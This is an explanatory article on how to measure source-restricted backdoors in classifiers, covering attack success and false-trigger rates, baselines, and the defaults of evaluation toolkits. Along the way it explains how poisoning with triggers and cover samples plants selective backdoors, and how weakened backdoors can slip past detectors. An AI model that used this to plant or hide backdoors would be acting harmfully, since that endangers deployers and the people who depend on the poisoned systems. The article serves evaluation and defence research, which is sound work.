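# Measuring attack success and false triggering for source-restricted classifier backdoors

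## What is a source-restricted backdoor, and what can be measured about it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the type of a road sign or the name of a person. To build one, developers gather many pictures with their correct labels, called the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its labels mostly agree with the ones supplied. They then run the finished model on a test set of pictures kept out of training and report its accuracy, which is the share of test pictures it labels correctly.

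A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input carries a particular trigger, a pattern or change that the attacker adds to the picture. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data. They copy some training pictures, add the trigger to the copies, give them the label that triggered pictures should receive later, and mix them in with the rest. The network then learns the link between trigger and label during normal training. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) dates the first such attacks on deep learning to 2017. It explains that testers who do not know the trigger miss the backdoor because, on pictures without the trigger, a backdoored model is about as accurate as a clean one.

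Attackers can also plant a backdoor by changing only the labels of the training images, as in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023). A trigger can alter the timing of a recording instead of adding a visible mark. *T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) does this with cameras that record changes in brightness over time, for example by delaying the recording or swapping some of its frames. These differences hardly affect measurement. In each case, the tester needs a model, a way to add the trigger to any test input, and a record of the labels the model outputs.

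A source-restricted backdoor makes a model assign the attacker's label to triggered inputs from chosen classes, while triggered inputs from other classes are still classified normally. For example, an attacker might want a company's face recogniser to mistake a system administrator for the chief executive when the administrator wears sunglasses with an unusual frame. The attacker also wants the recogniser to name other employees correctly when they wear the same glasses, and to name the administrator correctly without them. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives nearly the same example, in which the system takes a crooked administrator for the CEO. The administrator is the source class, whose triggered inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and the chief executive is the target class, the label those inputs should receive. Everyone else belongs to a non-source class.

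An attacker may restrict a backdoor to make accidental discovery less likely. If the glasses made the classifier identify every wearer as the chief executive, the first innocent colleague to try on a similar pair would expose the backdoor. *CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about eyeglasses, and *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) likewise remarks that somebody could find an unrestricted backdoor by accident. A backdoor that works on a single class is also much harder for several detectors to find, because they search for a pattern that pushes pictures of every class towards one label.

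The attacker needs the classifier to identify the administrator in the glasses as the chief executive, while still identifying everyone else in the glasses as themselves. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other, and you can't tell which has happened from a single success rate.

### Payloads

The payload is the mapping from true classes to attacker-chosen labels that the trigger is meant to produce. The table below shows three payloads for a recogniser that distinguishes only four people. Each entry is the label the attacker wants when the person in that row wears the glasses.

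| Person wearing the glasses | All-to-one | All-to-all | Source-restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Chief executive | Accountant | Chief executive |
| Accountant | Chief executive | Receptionist | Accountant |
| Receptionist | Chief executive | Chief executive | Receptionist |
| Chief executive | Chief executive | Administrator | Chief executive |

An all-to-one backdoor sends triggered inputs from every other class to one target class. The network can implement this by detecting the glasses, regardless of the face. This backdoor has no non-source classes, so the trigger cannot fire on the wrong person. An all-to-all backdoor sends each class to its own assigned wrong label, so the network must still identify the wearer to output that label. A source-restricted backdoor also depends on the face, because the same glasses must change the label for the administrator but not for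 the accountant.

In the formal set-up of Xiang and colleagues, an attack on a classifier with *K* classes can have from 1 to *K* − 1 source classes, and an attack with *K* − 1 is all-to-one. Experiments use quite different numbers of source classes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) uses one source class on a ten-class set of everyday objects, which leaves eight non-source classes besides the target. On a set of 43 kinds of traffic sign, it uses seven, which leaves 35. Pooling triggered images from all classes therefore mixes source and non-source images in different proportions from one experiment to the next, whether or not the models differ.

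A backdoor can also be restricted to part of a class. *LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) divides the pictures of one source class into several groups and gives each group its own trigger. The attack should work only when the trigger matches the group, so a source-class picture with another group's trigger should keep its correct label. The tester therefore has to record each picture's group and trigger as well as its class, because the class alone no longer determines which label the attacker intends.

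A cover sample is a triggered training input from a non-source class that keeps its correct label, such as a photograph of the accountant in the sunglasses, labelled as the accountant. Cover samples train the network to give the target label only when the trigger appears together with the features of a source class.

### The triggered confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each label the model can give. Each cell counts the test images of that row's class that received that column's label. The triggered confusion matrix is the same table for test images from every class, all carrying the trigger.

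For ten classes, the matrix of true class against predicted label has 100 cells, and each type of backdoor produces a different pattern in it. If the trigger has no effect and the model makes no errors, every image lies on the diagonal, where the label equals the true class. A perfect all-to-one backdoor moves every image into the target column. A perfect all-to-all backdoor moves the images in each row to one assigned cell off the diagonal. A perfect source-restricted backdoor moves only the images in the source rows into the target column and leaves the rest on the diagonal. Real models only approximate these patterns, and the measurements quantify how closely.

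For a source-restricted backdoor the rows fall into three groups, and a count in the target column means something different in each:

- In a source row, it is a success for the attacker.
- In a non-source row, it is a misfire. The model has given the target label to someone whom the attacker wanted it to leave alone.
- In the target row, it is simply the correct answer. A photograph of the chief executive in sunglasses should get the label "chief executive" from any competent model, with or without a backdoor.

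Images in the target row receive the attacker's label but are not source images, so someone could mistakenly count them as either successes or misfires. Neither makes sense, but a definition that refers only to "triggered images" or to "all other classes" allows one or the other.

Attack success, false triggering and clean accuracy all reduce to the same kind of fraction:

rate = (sum of the chosen cells) ÷ (number of images in the chosen rows)

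The attack success rate is the share of a stated set of triggered inputs that receives the attacker's label. The false trigger rate is the share of triggered non-source inputs that the model assigns to the target class. For a backdoor with a single target class, both rates count inputs in the target column of the confusion matrix for triggered inputs and differ only in which rows they include. Clean accuracy needs a separate confusion matrix for test images without the trigger, and is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of images. A third matrix is useful for the clean-model baseline, which is the rate at which a model trained without poisoning gives triggered images the target label through ordinary error.

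Researchers do not always add the trigger to every test image. Wang and colleagues, for instance, evaluate their models on 2,000 triggered source images, 2,000 triggered images from other classes and 4,000 clean images, and calculate one rate for each pool. This design is reasonable, and each rate is still a fraction of a set of images. But the makeup of the pools determines which images each rate counts, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot recalculate it for a different set.

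### A ten-class example

Suppose the face recogniser is trained to identify ten people, and the test set has 1,000 photographs of each, all wearing the trigger glasses. One person is the source (the administrator) and one is the target (the chief executive). The other eight are non-source colleagues, one of whom looks a good deal like the administrator. The counts are invented so that the backdoor works well on the source, often fires on the lookalike and occasionally fires on the other seven.

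| True class | Triggered test images | Labelled as the target | Labelled as anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source class (administrator) | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Similar non-source class (the lookalike) | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |
| Seven other non-source classes | 1,000 each | 50 each | 950 each |
| Target class (chief executive) | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |

This table is the triggered confusion matrix with its columns merged into two. The target column is unchanged, and it is all we need to measure attack success and false triggering. The last column combines every other label, so it doesn't show how many of the lookalike's 550 remaining photographs were classified correctly and how many were classified as a third colleague. Classifying a photograph of the accountant as the receptionist is not a false trigger in the sense used here, though the error could still lock the accountant out.

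The table also does not show what caused these results. A clean model might have mistaken some of the lookalike's 450 photographs for the chief executive anyway, perhaps because dark glasses hide the eyes, and finding out how many requires the clean-model baseline.

Each class has the same number of images, so pooling all the photographs of several people gives the same rate as calculating a rate for each person and averaging. The two methods can give different rates when classes are unequal, because a person with more photographs has more weight in the pool. Any difference between two rates for this model therefore comes only from the choice of cells and rows.

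### Published names for the same quantities

The literature has no standard terminology. Papers often call a source class a "victim class", and may call a source-restricted attack "source-specific" or "label-specific". Yang and colleagues call their version, which includes cover samples, a "mixed label" attack.

Many papers define the attack success rate without mentioning classes. Qiu and colleagues count the test samples with the trigger that receive the attacker's label, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, divides backdoor activations by triggered inputs. For an all-to-one backdoor, these definitions leave open only whether to include samples whose true class is the target. For a source-restricted backdoor, they leave open the main question, which is whether to include samples from outside the source classes. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers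 for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) uses the name "fooling rate" for the same quantity. Tang and colleagues are more careful and report both a targeted misclassification rate over the source classes and a global one over images of all classes. Jha and colleagues use "poison test accuracy", which treats the attacker's label as the correct answer. They define it over a subset of the test set without naming the classes in that subset.

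Misfires have at least four names. Yang and colleagues give the clearest definition because they explicitly exclude the target class. They define collateral damage, a term Xiang and colleagues had used earlier, as the fraction of triggered images from classes other than the source and target that the model assigns to the target class. Cheng and colleagues define "ASR-other-label" using images of other classes, but elsewhere in their paper the non-victim classes are all those except the victim class, which read literally includes the target. Miah and colleagues report a "false trigger rate" without a formula, and their set of triggered non-victim training data also formally includes the target class.

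Two of these names have a second meaning. In work on detection, a false positive is usually a clean model that a detector wrongly flags as backdoored, which is unrelated to the false positive rate of Wang and colleagues. In *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of object detection where the trigger is a spatial relation between two objects, the false trigger rate covers video frames where the backdoor fires even though the relation does not meet the attacker's condition, so no valid trigger is present. In a source-restricted attack, the trigger is present but the input belongs to the wrong class.

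| Published name | Used by | Triggered images in the denominator | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification rate | Tang and colleagues | Source classes | Attack success rate |
| Poison test accuracy | Jha and colleagues | A subset of the test set, classes not named in the definition | Attack success rate |
| False positive rate | Wang and colleagues | Non-source classes | False trigger rate |
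| False trigger rate | Miah and colleagues | Non-source classes, no formula given | False trigger rate |
| ASR-other-label | Cheng and colleagues | Classes other than the victim class, with the trigger that fits the image's group | False trigger rate |
| Collateral damage rate | Yang and colleagues | Classes that are neither source nor target | False trigger rate |

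## Which test inputs should count towards the attack success rate?

In the ten-class example, the model labels 2,730 of the 10,000 triggered photographs as the chief executive. Of these, 950 show the administrator, 800 show colleagues whom the attacker wanted the model to label as usual, and 980 show the chief executive. Researchers disagree about which of these groups should count towards the attack success rate and how many photographs to divide by. The four conventions below give this model success rates from 17.5% to 95.0%.

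### Four ways to count

For each class, *n* is the number of triggered test images and *h* is the number of those that the model labels as the target. Under each convention, the attack success rate is the sum of *h* over some classes divided by the sum of *n* over some classes.

| Convention | Formula | Ten-class example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only rate | Σ*h* over source classes ÷ Σ*n* over source classes | 950 ÷ 1,000 | 95.0% |
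| Non-target rate | Σ*h* outside the target class ÷ Σ*n* outside the target class | 1,750 ÷ 9,000 | 19.4% |
| All-inputs rate | Σ*h* over all classes ÷ Σ*n* over all classes | 2,730 ÷ 10,000 | 27.3% |
| Full-denominator rate | Σ*h* outside the target class ÷ Σ*n* over all classes | 1,750 ÷ 10,000 | 17.5% |

The source-only rate measures how likely the administrator is to pass as the chief executive by putting on the glasses. This is the attacker's goal, so it is the natural definition of "success" for a source-restricted backdoor. But the rate doesn't measure how the model classifies anyone else, so it would still be 95.0% if the model mistook all eight colleagues for the chief executive every time.

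The non-target rate measures how often the classifier mistakes a random person wearing the glasses, other than the chief executive, for the chief executive. For an all-to-one backdoor, this equals the source-only rate, because every class outside the target is a source class. For a source-restricted backdoor, it counts both successes and misfires, so a higher value isn't necessarily better for the attacker. In the example, a perfect source-restricted backdoor would fire on the administrator's 1,000 photographs and no others, scoring 1,000 ÷ 9,000, or 11.1%, while the leaky backdoor scores 19.4%. A perfect backdoor's score also changes with the number of source classes. Yang and colleagues use one source class out of ten in one set-up and seven out of 43 in the other. If the classes were equal in size, perfect backdoors would score 11.1% and 16.7% respectively.

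The all-inputs rate measures how often the model outputs "chief executive" when everybody wears the glasses. That might interest someone who monitors the model's outputs but can't see who is in front of the camera. But it is a poor measure of attack success because it counts the model's correct answers as successful attacks.

The full-denominator rate measures what share of the whole test set the model wrongly assigns to the target class. It roughly indicates the total damage if everyone wore the glasses. Its drawback is that it can never reach 100%, because the denominator includes the target class's own images, which can't count as successes.

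The table gives reference points for reading the four scales. It assumes ten classes of equal size and a model that makes only the errors the attacker intends.

| Convention | No backdoor | Perfect source-restricted backdoor, one source class | Perfect all-to-one backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only rate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-target rate | 0% | 11.1% | 100% |
| All-inputs rate | 10% | 20% | 100% |
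| Full-denominator rate | 0% | 10% | 90% |

A reported success rate of 20% could therefore mean a flawless source-restricted backdoor or a feeble all-to-one backdoor.

### How much the target class adds

The all-inputs rate is the only one of the four that is above zero for a clean, error-free model. To see how large the effect is, suppose a test set has *N* triggered inputs and a share *p* of them belongs to the target class. The model still gives the target label to a share *r* of those, which adds *p* × *r* × *N* inputs to the count. The other (1 − *p*) × *N* inputs get the target label at some rate that the tester actually wants to know; call it the true rate. Adding the two groups and dividing by *N* gives:

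reported rate = (1 − *p*) × true rate + *p* × *r*

In the ten-class example, *p* is 0.1, *r* is 0.98 and the true rate outside the target class is 19.4%. The formula gives 0.9 × 19.4% + 0.1 × 98% = 27.3%, which matches the table. It also works for smaller pools. If a tester pooled only the administrator's and the chief executive's photographs, *p* would be 0.5 and the reported rate would be 96.5% instead of 95.0%.

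When the backdoor has no effect, the true rate is close to zero, but the reported rate is about *p* × *r*. For a decent classifier, *r* is near 1, so the reported rate can't fall much below *p*, the target class's share of the test set. The next table uses *r* = 1.

| Test set | Reported when the true rate is 0% | Reported when it is 50% | Reported when it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten balanced classes | 10% | 55% | 95.5% |
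| Two balanced classes | 50% | 75% | 97.5% |
| Fraud data, target class 99.8% of inputs | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Published results show the floor. In *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a backdoor that leaves the picture untouched and activates when someone quantises the model, which means compressing it by storing its numbers with less precision. The compressed model should then give every picture the target label. They also tried quantisation methods other than the one they had used in training, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten balanced classes. In three of these mismatched trials the backdoor hardly worked, with an attack success rate of 0.10% or less. Yet 10.09%, 10.19% and 10.23% of all test pictures received the target label in those trials, and almost all of these pictures belong to the target class.

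Including the target class introduces an error of *p* × (*r* − true rate), which shrinks as the attack gets stronger. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put a small white square on test images of digits and clothing, using only images whose true class was not the target. Their lowest success rate was 96.67%. If they had included the target class and the model had labelled all of it correctly, the rate would have been 97.0%, a difference too small to change the conclusion.

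For weak backdoors, the choice of which test inputs to count can decide the result. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) start from a model with a strong all-to-one backdoor and weaken it by training on triggered images with the correct labels until the success rate falls below a chosen limit without reaching zero. They argue that attackers can lower the success rate to escape detectors, which mostly look for a strong response to the trigger. After each round of training, they measure the rate on triggered images from outside the target class, so a backdoor that fires on 5% of those images scores 5%. On ten balanced classes, the all-inputs rate for the same model would be 14.5%, and a limit of 10% would be almost impossible to meet unless the model started misclassifying images from the target class.

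Their work also shows a limit of all four conventions. Each one averages over test inputs, but the attacker in their scenario keeps a copy of the model, tries many inputs in private and submits only one that works. A low average success rate therefore does not protect against this attacker.

### The fraud dataset

At least one published experiment uses data that could produce a floor of 99.8%. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) attack models that classify rows of a table, such as bank records. One of their datasets contains 284,807 credit-card transactions, of which 99.8% are legitimate and 0.2% fraudulent. A fraudster would want the trigger to make the model output "legitimate". If the tester counts all inputs, a trigger with no effect has a success rate of about 99.8%.

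Tajalli and colleagues define the attack success rate as the proportion of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the target label. They do not specify which classes those inputs come from. They exclude the target class when they design the trigger, but don't repeat that restriction when they define the metric.

Their results suggest that they counted inputs from the target class. With "legitimate" as the target, most of the success rates they report lie between 99.85% and 99.88%. The whole dataset has only 492 fraudulent transactions. If only those counted, a single failure would lower the rate to 99.80%, so no single run could produce a figure between 99.80% and 100%. An average over several runs could, so the reported rates don't prove that the target class was counted.

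One of their other results fits this reading less well. On a census dataset, they ran an older attack, Tabdoor, with a target class that makes up 24% of the rows, and its success rate on one model was 2.02%. A rate over all inputs can only be that low if the trigger made the model misclassify more than nine in ten of the target-class rows. That is possible, since Tabdoor overwrites the most important columns with their most common values, but one wouldn't expect it from a backdoor meant to produce that class.

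If the fraud figures do include legitimate transactions, readers cannot work out how often the trigger works on frauds, because the reported figure almost entirely measures *r*. With a reported rate of 99.86% and the exact count of 492 frauds, the formula gives a success rate on frauds of about 19% if the model labels every triggered legitimate transaction as legitimate, and about 77% if it gets one in a thousand of them wrong.

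When "fraud" is the target, including the target class makes almost no difference because it is only 0.2% of the data. The attack's failures are therefore easy to see. With the TabNet model, the success rate dropped to 95.15% at one poisoning level and to about 86% at another. If "legitimate" had been the target and the trigger had failed on 14% of the fraud inputs, the all-inputs rate would have fallen by only about 0.02 percentage points.

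### What published definitions leave open

Khan and Abusaqer explicitly exclude the target class, as do Riaz and Yu. Both papers study all-to-one backdoors, for which this exclusion is enough. Applying the same definition to a source-restricted backdoor gives the non-target rate, which is 19.4% in the example.

Definitions that refer only to "triggered inputs", like those in *SoK* and *CatBack*, are harder to use. Under such a definition, the attack success rate in the ten-class example could be 95.0%, 19.4% or 27.3%, depending on which images the tester adds the trigger to.

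A paper's printed formula doesn't always show which inputs were counted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues define the full-denominator rate as the number of successes outside the target class divided by the size of the whole test set. On CIFAR-10 this caps the rate at 90%, but they report rates of up to 96.63%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one of their compressed models gives every picture the target label. The formula should then produce a rate near 99%, but they report 68.67%, so their table can't follow their formula. Wherever the compressed model always outputs the target, the reported rate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the model's ordinary accuracy, as one would expect if they had counted only pictures that the model classified correctly before compression.

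This case is extreme, but it shows why a formula is worth checking against the results. If a reported rate is higher than its stated denominator allows, the authors must have computed something else.

### Several source classes

With more than one source class, the tester still has to choose how to combine them. The pooled rate adds up the successes in all source classes and divides by the total number of source images. The class-averaged rate works out a separate rate for each source class and takes the mean:

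pooled rate = Σ*h* ÷ Σ*n*

class-averaged rate = Σ(*h* ÷ *n*) ÷ number of source classes

Suppose the attacker in the example also wants a night guard to pass as the chief executive, and the test set has only 100 photographs of the guard. The trigger works on 30 of them, and it still works on 950 of the 1,000 photographs of the administrator.

| Source class | Triggered images | Labelled as the target | Rate |
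|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |
| Night guard | 100 | 30 | 30.0% |
| Pooled | 1,100 | 980 | 89.1% |
| Class-averaged | | | 62.5% |

The pooled rate is the chance of success for a source image drawn at random from this test set. It is the better choice if the test set reflects how often each person will appear in use, but often the number of images per person only reflects how easy they were to collect. The class-averaged rate weights the two people equally, so it depends heavily on the guard's 100 photographs. Neither rate shows that the backdoor mostly fails for the guard, so with only a few source classes it is better to report the rate for each class.

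Unequal classes are common. *CatBack* includes a forest-cover dataset with seven classes, the largest of which has 49% of the rows and the smallest 0.6%. If an all-to-one trigger always failed on the smallest class and always worked on the others, the pooled rate over the six source classes would be about 99%, and the class average would be 83.3%. Tajalli and colleagues report rates mostly above 99.8% for this dataset, which are too high for such a failure to have occurred, but a pooled rate of 99% would not rule it out.

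### Confidence thresholds

So far, an image has counted as a success whenever the classifier predicted the target label. Most classifiers also output a confidence score for each label, with the scores adding up to 1. In a ten-class model, the highest score can be only slightly above 0.1, and a real access system would probably not open a door with a score that low. A tester can therefore choose to count a success only if the classifier predicts the target label with a score of at least some threshold, such as 0.85.

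A threshold can only lower the number of successes. If the threshold is 0.85 and 870 of the administrator's 950 successful photographs reach it, the source-only rate falls from 95.0% to 87.0%, although the model hasn't changed. Two papers would report different results for identical models if only one of them used a threshold.

The choice of denominator also matters when the system rejects images. Suppose 870 of the administrator's 1,000 photographs succeed, the model gives some other label with high confidence to 20, and the system rejects the remaining 110. Dividing the 870 successes by all 1,000 photographs gives 87.0%, the chance that a single attempt gets the administrator through the door. Dividing by the 890 photographs that the system accepted gives 97.8%, which is the chance of success given that the system accepts the photograph and leaves out the 110 rejected attempts.

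Thresholds can also change how selective a backdoor looks. If the lookalike's 450 misfires mostly have scores around 0.6, a threshold of 0.85 removes nearly all of them but few of the attacker's successes on the administrator. The result may fairly describe a system that applies the threshold, but it makes the backdoor look much more selective than it is when a system accepts the top label whatever its score.

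### What toolkits compute by default

Many researchers don't write their own evaluation code, so a toolkit's default can settle the convention without anyone having made a decision.

Armory, a toolkit for testing models against attacks, has the default best suited to source-restricted backdoors. According to Armory's *Poisoning* (2022), a page of its documentation, its attack success rate is the percentage of source-class examples that the model misclassifies as the target. In the ten-class example that is 95.0%. Armory computes three more figures by default:

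- accuracy on all clean test data
- accuracy on clean test data from the source class
- accuracy on the whole test set when only the source-class images carry the trigger

None of Armory's four default metrics involves a triggered image from a non-source class, so they would be the same whether the model confused the lookalike with the chief executive on 450 triggered photographs or on none.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a large collection of attacks and defences with a shared test procedure. It describes the attack success rate as the accuracy of poisoned samples "to the target class", which doesn't settle whether target-class images count. BackdoorBench most likely excludes them from both this rate and robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their original class. The paper states that the two rates can never add up to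 more than 1, and that is guaranteed only if the target class is left out. Otherwise, a triggered photograph of the chief executive could count in both rates, because "chief executive" is both the attacker's label and the original one. With ten balanced classes, a perfect all-to-one backdoor would then have a success rate of 100% and a robust accuracy of 10%, which add up to 110%.

Whether the attack success rate includes inputs from the target class also affects how Wu and colleagues rate defences. Their rating adds 1 to the drop in attack success rate, subtracts any loss of clean accuracy, and halves the result. A defence that removes a perfect all-to-one backdoor without reducing clean accuracy gets (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1. If the success rate included the target class, it could fall only from 100% to 10% on ten balanced classes, and the same defence would get 0.95. With two balanced classes it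 would get 0.75.

Users of BackdoorBench can recompute the rate for any set of classes, whatever the default. BackdoorBench's *Build Your Own Backdoor Dataset* explains that the software stores each triggered image's original label next to the attacker's label, and returns both along with the image's position in the dataset. A tester who also saves the model's predictions can use this information to fill in the whole triggered confusion matrix.

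BackdoorMBTI, which handles text, audio and video as well as images, seems to use the all-inputs rate by default. In the test mode described in its *Poison Dataset Wrapper* documentation, the software gives every sample the target label as its "correct" answer. If the triggered test files cover every class, accuracy on this set is the all-inputs rate, which is 27.3% in the example. An option called "pop" removes classes but is off by default. Turning it on may not fix the problem, because the documentation describes it as removing the classes that do *not* match the target label. Taken literally, that would leave only photographs of the chief executive, and the "success rate" would be 98.0% for this model and about as high for a clean one.

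SecML-Torch, a library for testing the security of models, appears to let the user decide which inputs count. Its attack success metric, defined in *Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification*, builds on the accuracy metric, which divides the number of matching labels by the number of samples it receives. The same metric would therefore give the source-only rate if a tester passes in only the administrator's photographs, and the all-inputs rate if the tester passes in the whole triggered test set.

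## How much of the success rate would appear without a backdoor?

Without a backdoor, a model that makes no mistakes has a source-only rate of 0%, but real classifiers sometimes give a source image the target label. If the administrator looks like the chief executive, a clean model will sometimes confuse the two. The trigger can also cause errors by itself, for example when dark glasses hide the eyes. Both kinds of error count towards the attack success rate, although they can occur without a backdoor.

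### Three baselines

A baseline here is the rate at which source images get the target label when the tester leaves out the poisoning, the trigger or both. The table below extends the ten-class example with more invented counts. Each cell shows how many of the administrator's 1,000 photographs the model labels as the chief executive.

| Model | Without the glasses | With the glasses |
|---|---|---|
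| Trained on clean data | 20 | 60 |
| Trained on poisoned data | 50 | 950 |

The clean model confuses these two people in 2% of untriggered photographs and 6% of triggered ones. The 6% rate is the clean-model baseline, which includes the 2% confusion that occurs without the trigger. The extra 4 points come from the glasses hiding part of the face.

The poisoned model has a 5% success rate on photographs without the trigger, 3 points higher than the clean model. The difference arises because poisoning partly taught the network to link the administrator's face with the chief executive's name even when the trigger is absent.

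Comparing 95% with 6% shows what the poisoning achieved, and comparing 95% with 5% shows how much the administrator gains by putting on the glasses in front of this model.

Many papers report no baseline. *SoK* defines attack success using only the poisoned model. Khan and Abusaqer trained a clean version of every classifier and published its accuracy, but not how often it gives the target label to triggered images. Their success rates were at least 96.67%, so they could hardly have mistaken ordinary errors for a backdoor. The omission matters much more when the success rate is low, as it is after a good defence.

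### The floors in the FLIP audit

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured the clean-model baseline for FLIP, the attack by Jha and colleagues that changes only training labels. The attacker changed 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10. At test time, the trigger is a faint wave pattern across the whole picture.

They kept the original paper's name, "poison test accuracy", and specified the denominator as the 1,000 test images of the source class, all with the trigger. For the truck-to-deer attack, the rate is the share of the 1,000 triggered truck images that the model labels as deer.

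Dey and Islam then trained the same kind of network on correct labels and measured the same rate, which they call the clean-label floor. It was 0.001 for truck→deer (one truck labelled as a deer) and 0.061 for dog→cat (61 dogs labelled as cats). They argue that success rates for different class pairs cannot be compared without these floors, because a clean model already confuses dogs with cats but almost never confuses trucks with deer.

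They attribute the floor to ordinary confusion between classes. That is probably right, because the wave pattern changes each pixel by at most 6 steps out of 255. But they measured the floor with the pattern present, so it would also include any errors the pattern causes. Testing the clean model on the same dogs without the pattern would separate those errors from ordinary confusion.

If a defence leaves an attack success rate of 7%, 70 of every 1,000 source images are still classified as the target. For truck→deer, a clean model misclassifies only one truck in 1,000 as a deer, so nearly all of the 7% comes from the surviving backdoor. For dog→cat, a clean model already misclassifies 61 dogs in 1,000 as cats. The difference of nine images tells us little, since retraining the same network can easily change the count by that many. Counting a defence as successful only if the rate falls below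 5% would be unfair for dog→cat, because a model that nobody had attacked would fail.

The floors also change how to read the defences that Dey and Islam tested. Their own method uses a separate, public image model to find training images that seem mislabelled, deletes them, and retrains the classifier. On truck→deer it cut the success rate from 99.73% to 0.20%, so the backdoor is essentially gone. On dog→cat it cut the rate from 94.67% to 24.30%. Subtracting the floor from both dog→cat rates leaves 18.2 of the original 88.6 points, so the remaining share of the attack is closer to a fifth than to the figure of about a quarter that they give.

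Their comparison of class pairs uses uncorrected rates. The method left success rates of 24.3% on dog→cat, 24.4% on cat→dog and 24.6% on car→truck, and they conclude that the three results show no ordering. Equal rates imply equally strong surviving backdoors only if a clean model would give the target label to triggered images equally often on each pair. If a clean model labelled 2% of triggered cars as trucks but a higher share of triggered dogs as cats, more of the backdoor would have survived on car→truck than on dog→cat.

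### Two ways to correct for the baseline

The simplest correction is to subtract:

difference = rate − baseline

In the administrator's case, the difference is 95% − 6% = 89 percentage points. The poisoned model gave the attacker 89 more successes per 100 photographs than a clean model would have.

The difference cannot reach 100 points unless the baseline is zero. On dog→cat, even a perfect attack would score only 93.9. The second correction rescales the result so that a perfect attack always scores 100%:

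rescaled rate = (rate − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

For the administrator, this gives 0.89 ÷ 0.94 = 94.7%. The formula follows from assuming that a clean model would give a share *b* of the images the target label anyway, and that the backdoor converts a share *s* of the others. The measured rate is then *b* + (1 − *b*) × *s*, and solving for *s* gives the formula.

*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed the difference as a standard measure for text classifiers. They trained one model on clean data and one on poisoned data, then ran both on the same triggered texts. Some of their triggers are a style or a sentence structure, so adding the trigger means rewriting the whole sentence, for example as poetry. The table applies both corrections to three of their results and to the dog→cat results of Dey and Islam. SPECTRE, which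 appears in the dog→cat results, is an older defence that searches for outliers inside the poisoned model.

| Attack | Baseline | Rate | Difference (points) | Rescaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetic style, hate-speech detection | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.5 | 13.0% |
| Sentence structure, sentiment | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.7 | 97.6% |
| Fixed inserted text, sentiment | 8.92% | 100% | 91.1 | 100% |
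| FLIP dog→cat, no defence | 6.1% | 94.67% | 88.6 | 94.3% |
| FLIP dog→cat, SPECTRE | 6.1% | 51.30% | 45.2 | 48.1% |
| FLIP dog→cat, Dey and Islam's method | 6.1% | 24.30% | 18.2 | 19.4% |

The success rate in the first row is high, but poisoning the training data added only 1.5 points to what rewriting the texts as poetry had already achieved. Shen and colleagues give two reasons why their baselines are so high. Rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data, which they found in 21.1% of one set of sentiment texts rewritten as poetry. It can also change a text's meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. A third possibility is that some test texts had the target label to begin with, since their definition doesn't exclude them.

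The two corrections also disagree most in that row. The clean model left only 11.45% of the texts for the backdoor to convert, and the rescaled rate measures success on that small remainder, so a one-point error in the measured rate would change the rescaled rate by almost nine points. When the baseline is this high, reporting both original rates is better than reporting any corrected figure.

Both corrections assume that the two models differ only in the poisoning, so the models should have the same architecture and training procedure and be tested on the same triggered images. If the poisoned model has been through a defence, the clean model should go through it too. SPECTRE deleted a fifth of the training images in every class, and the retrained dog→cat model had a clean accuracy of 89.12%, against 92.57% for a model trained on correct labels. The retrained model may well confuse more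 than 6.1% of dogs with cats for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. If so, 45.2 points overstates the backdoor's remaining effect.

Rescaling the rate also requires assuming that the poisoned model still gives the target label to every image that the clean model mislabels as the target. Poisoning can change which images a model gets wrong, so the assumption holds only approximately.

Shen and colleagues define their measure as an absolute value, which is a mistake for defended models. With a baseline of 6%, success rates of 3% and 9% would both give a difference of 3 points. Keeping the sign would distinguish the two cases.

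### Counting only inputs that were correct before the trigger

Another approach needs no clean model. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, run the poisoned model on test inputs without the trigger. They keep the correctly classified inputs from outside the target class, add the trigger, and count how many then get the target label. Their stated aim is to exclude errors unrelated to the backdoor.

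This selection excludes a dog that the model already labels as a cat, but it still counts errors that the trigger would cause in a clean model. For example, if a clean model recognises the administrator's bare face but mistakes the same face in dark glasses for the chief executive's, the photograph would still count as a success.

The selection also changes which images the rate covers. A model tends to classify the easy images correctly, and the trigger may work better or worse on those than on the rest. Miah and colleagues tested a source-restricted version of their delay trigger on a model that correctly classified only 49.67% of untriggered source images. The attack success rate over all source images was 83.67%. Keeping only the correctly classified images would drop about half of them, and the rate on the remaining images could be anywhere from 67% to 100%, depending on how many of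 the failed attacks were on those images.

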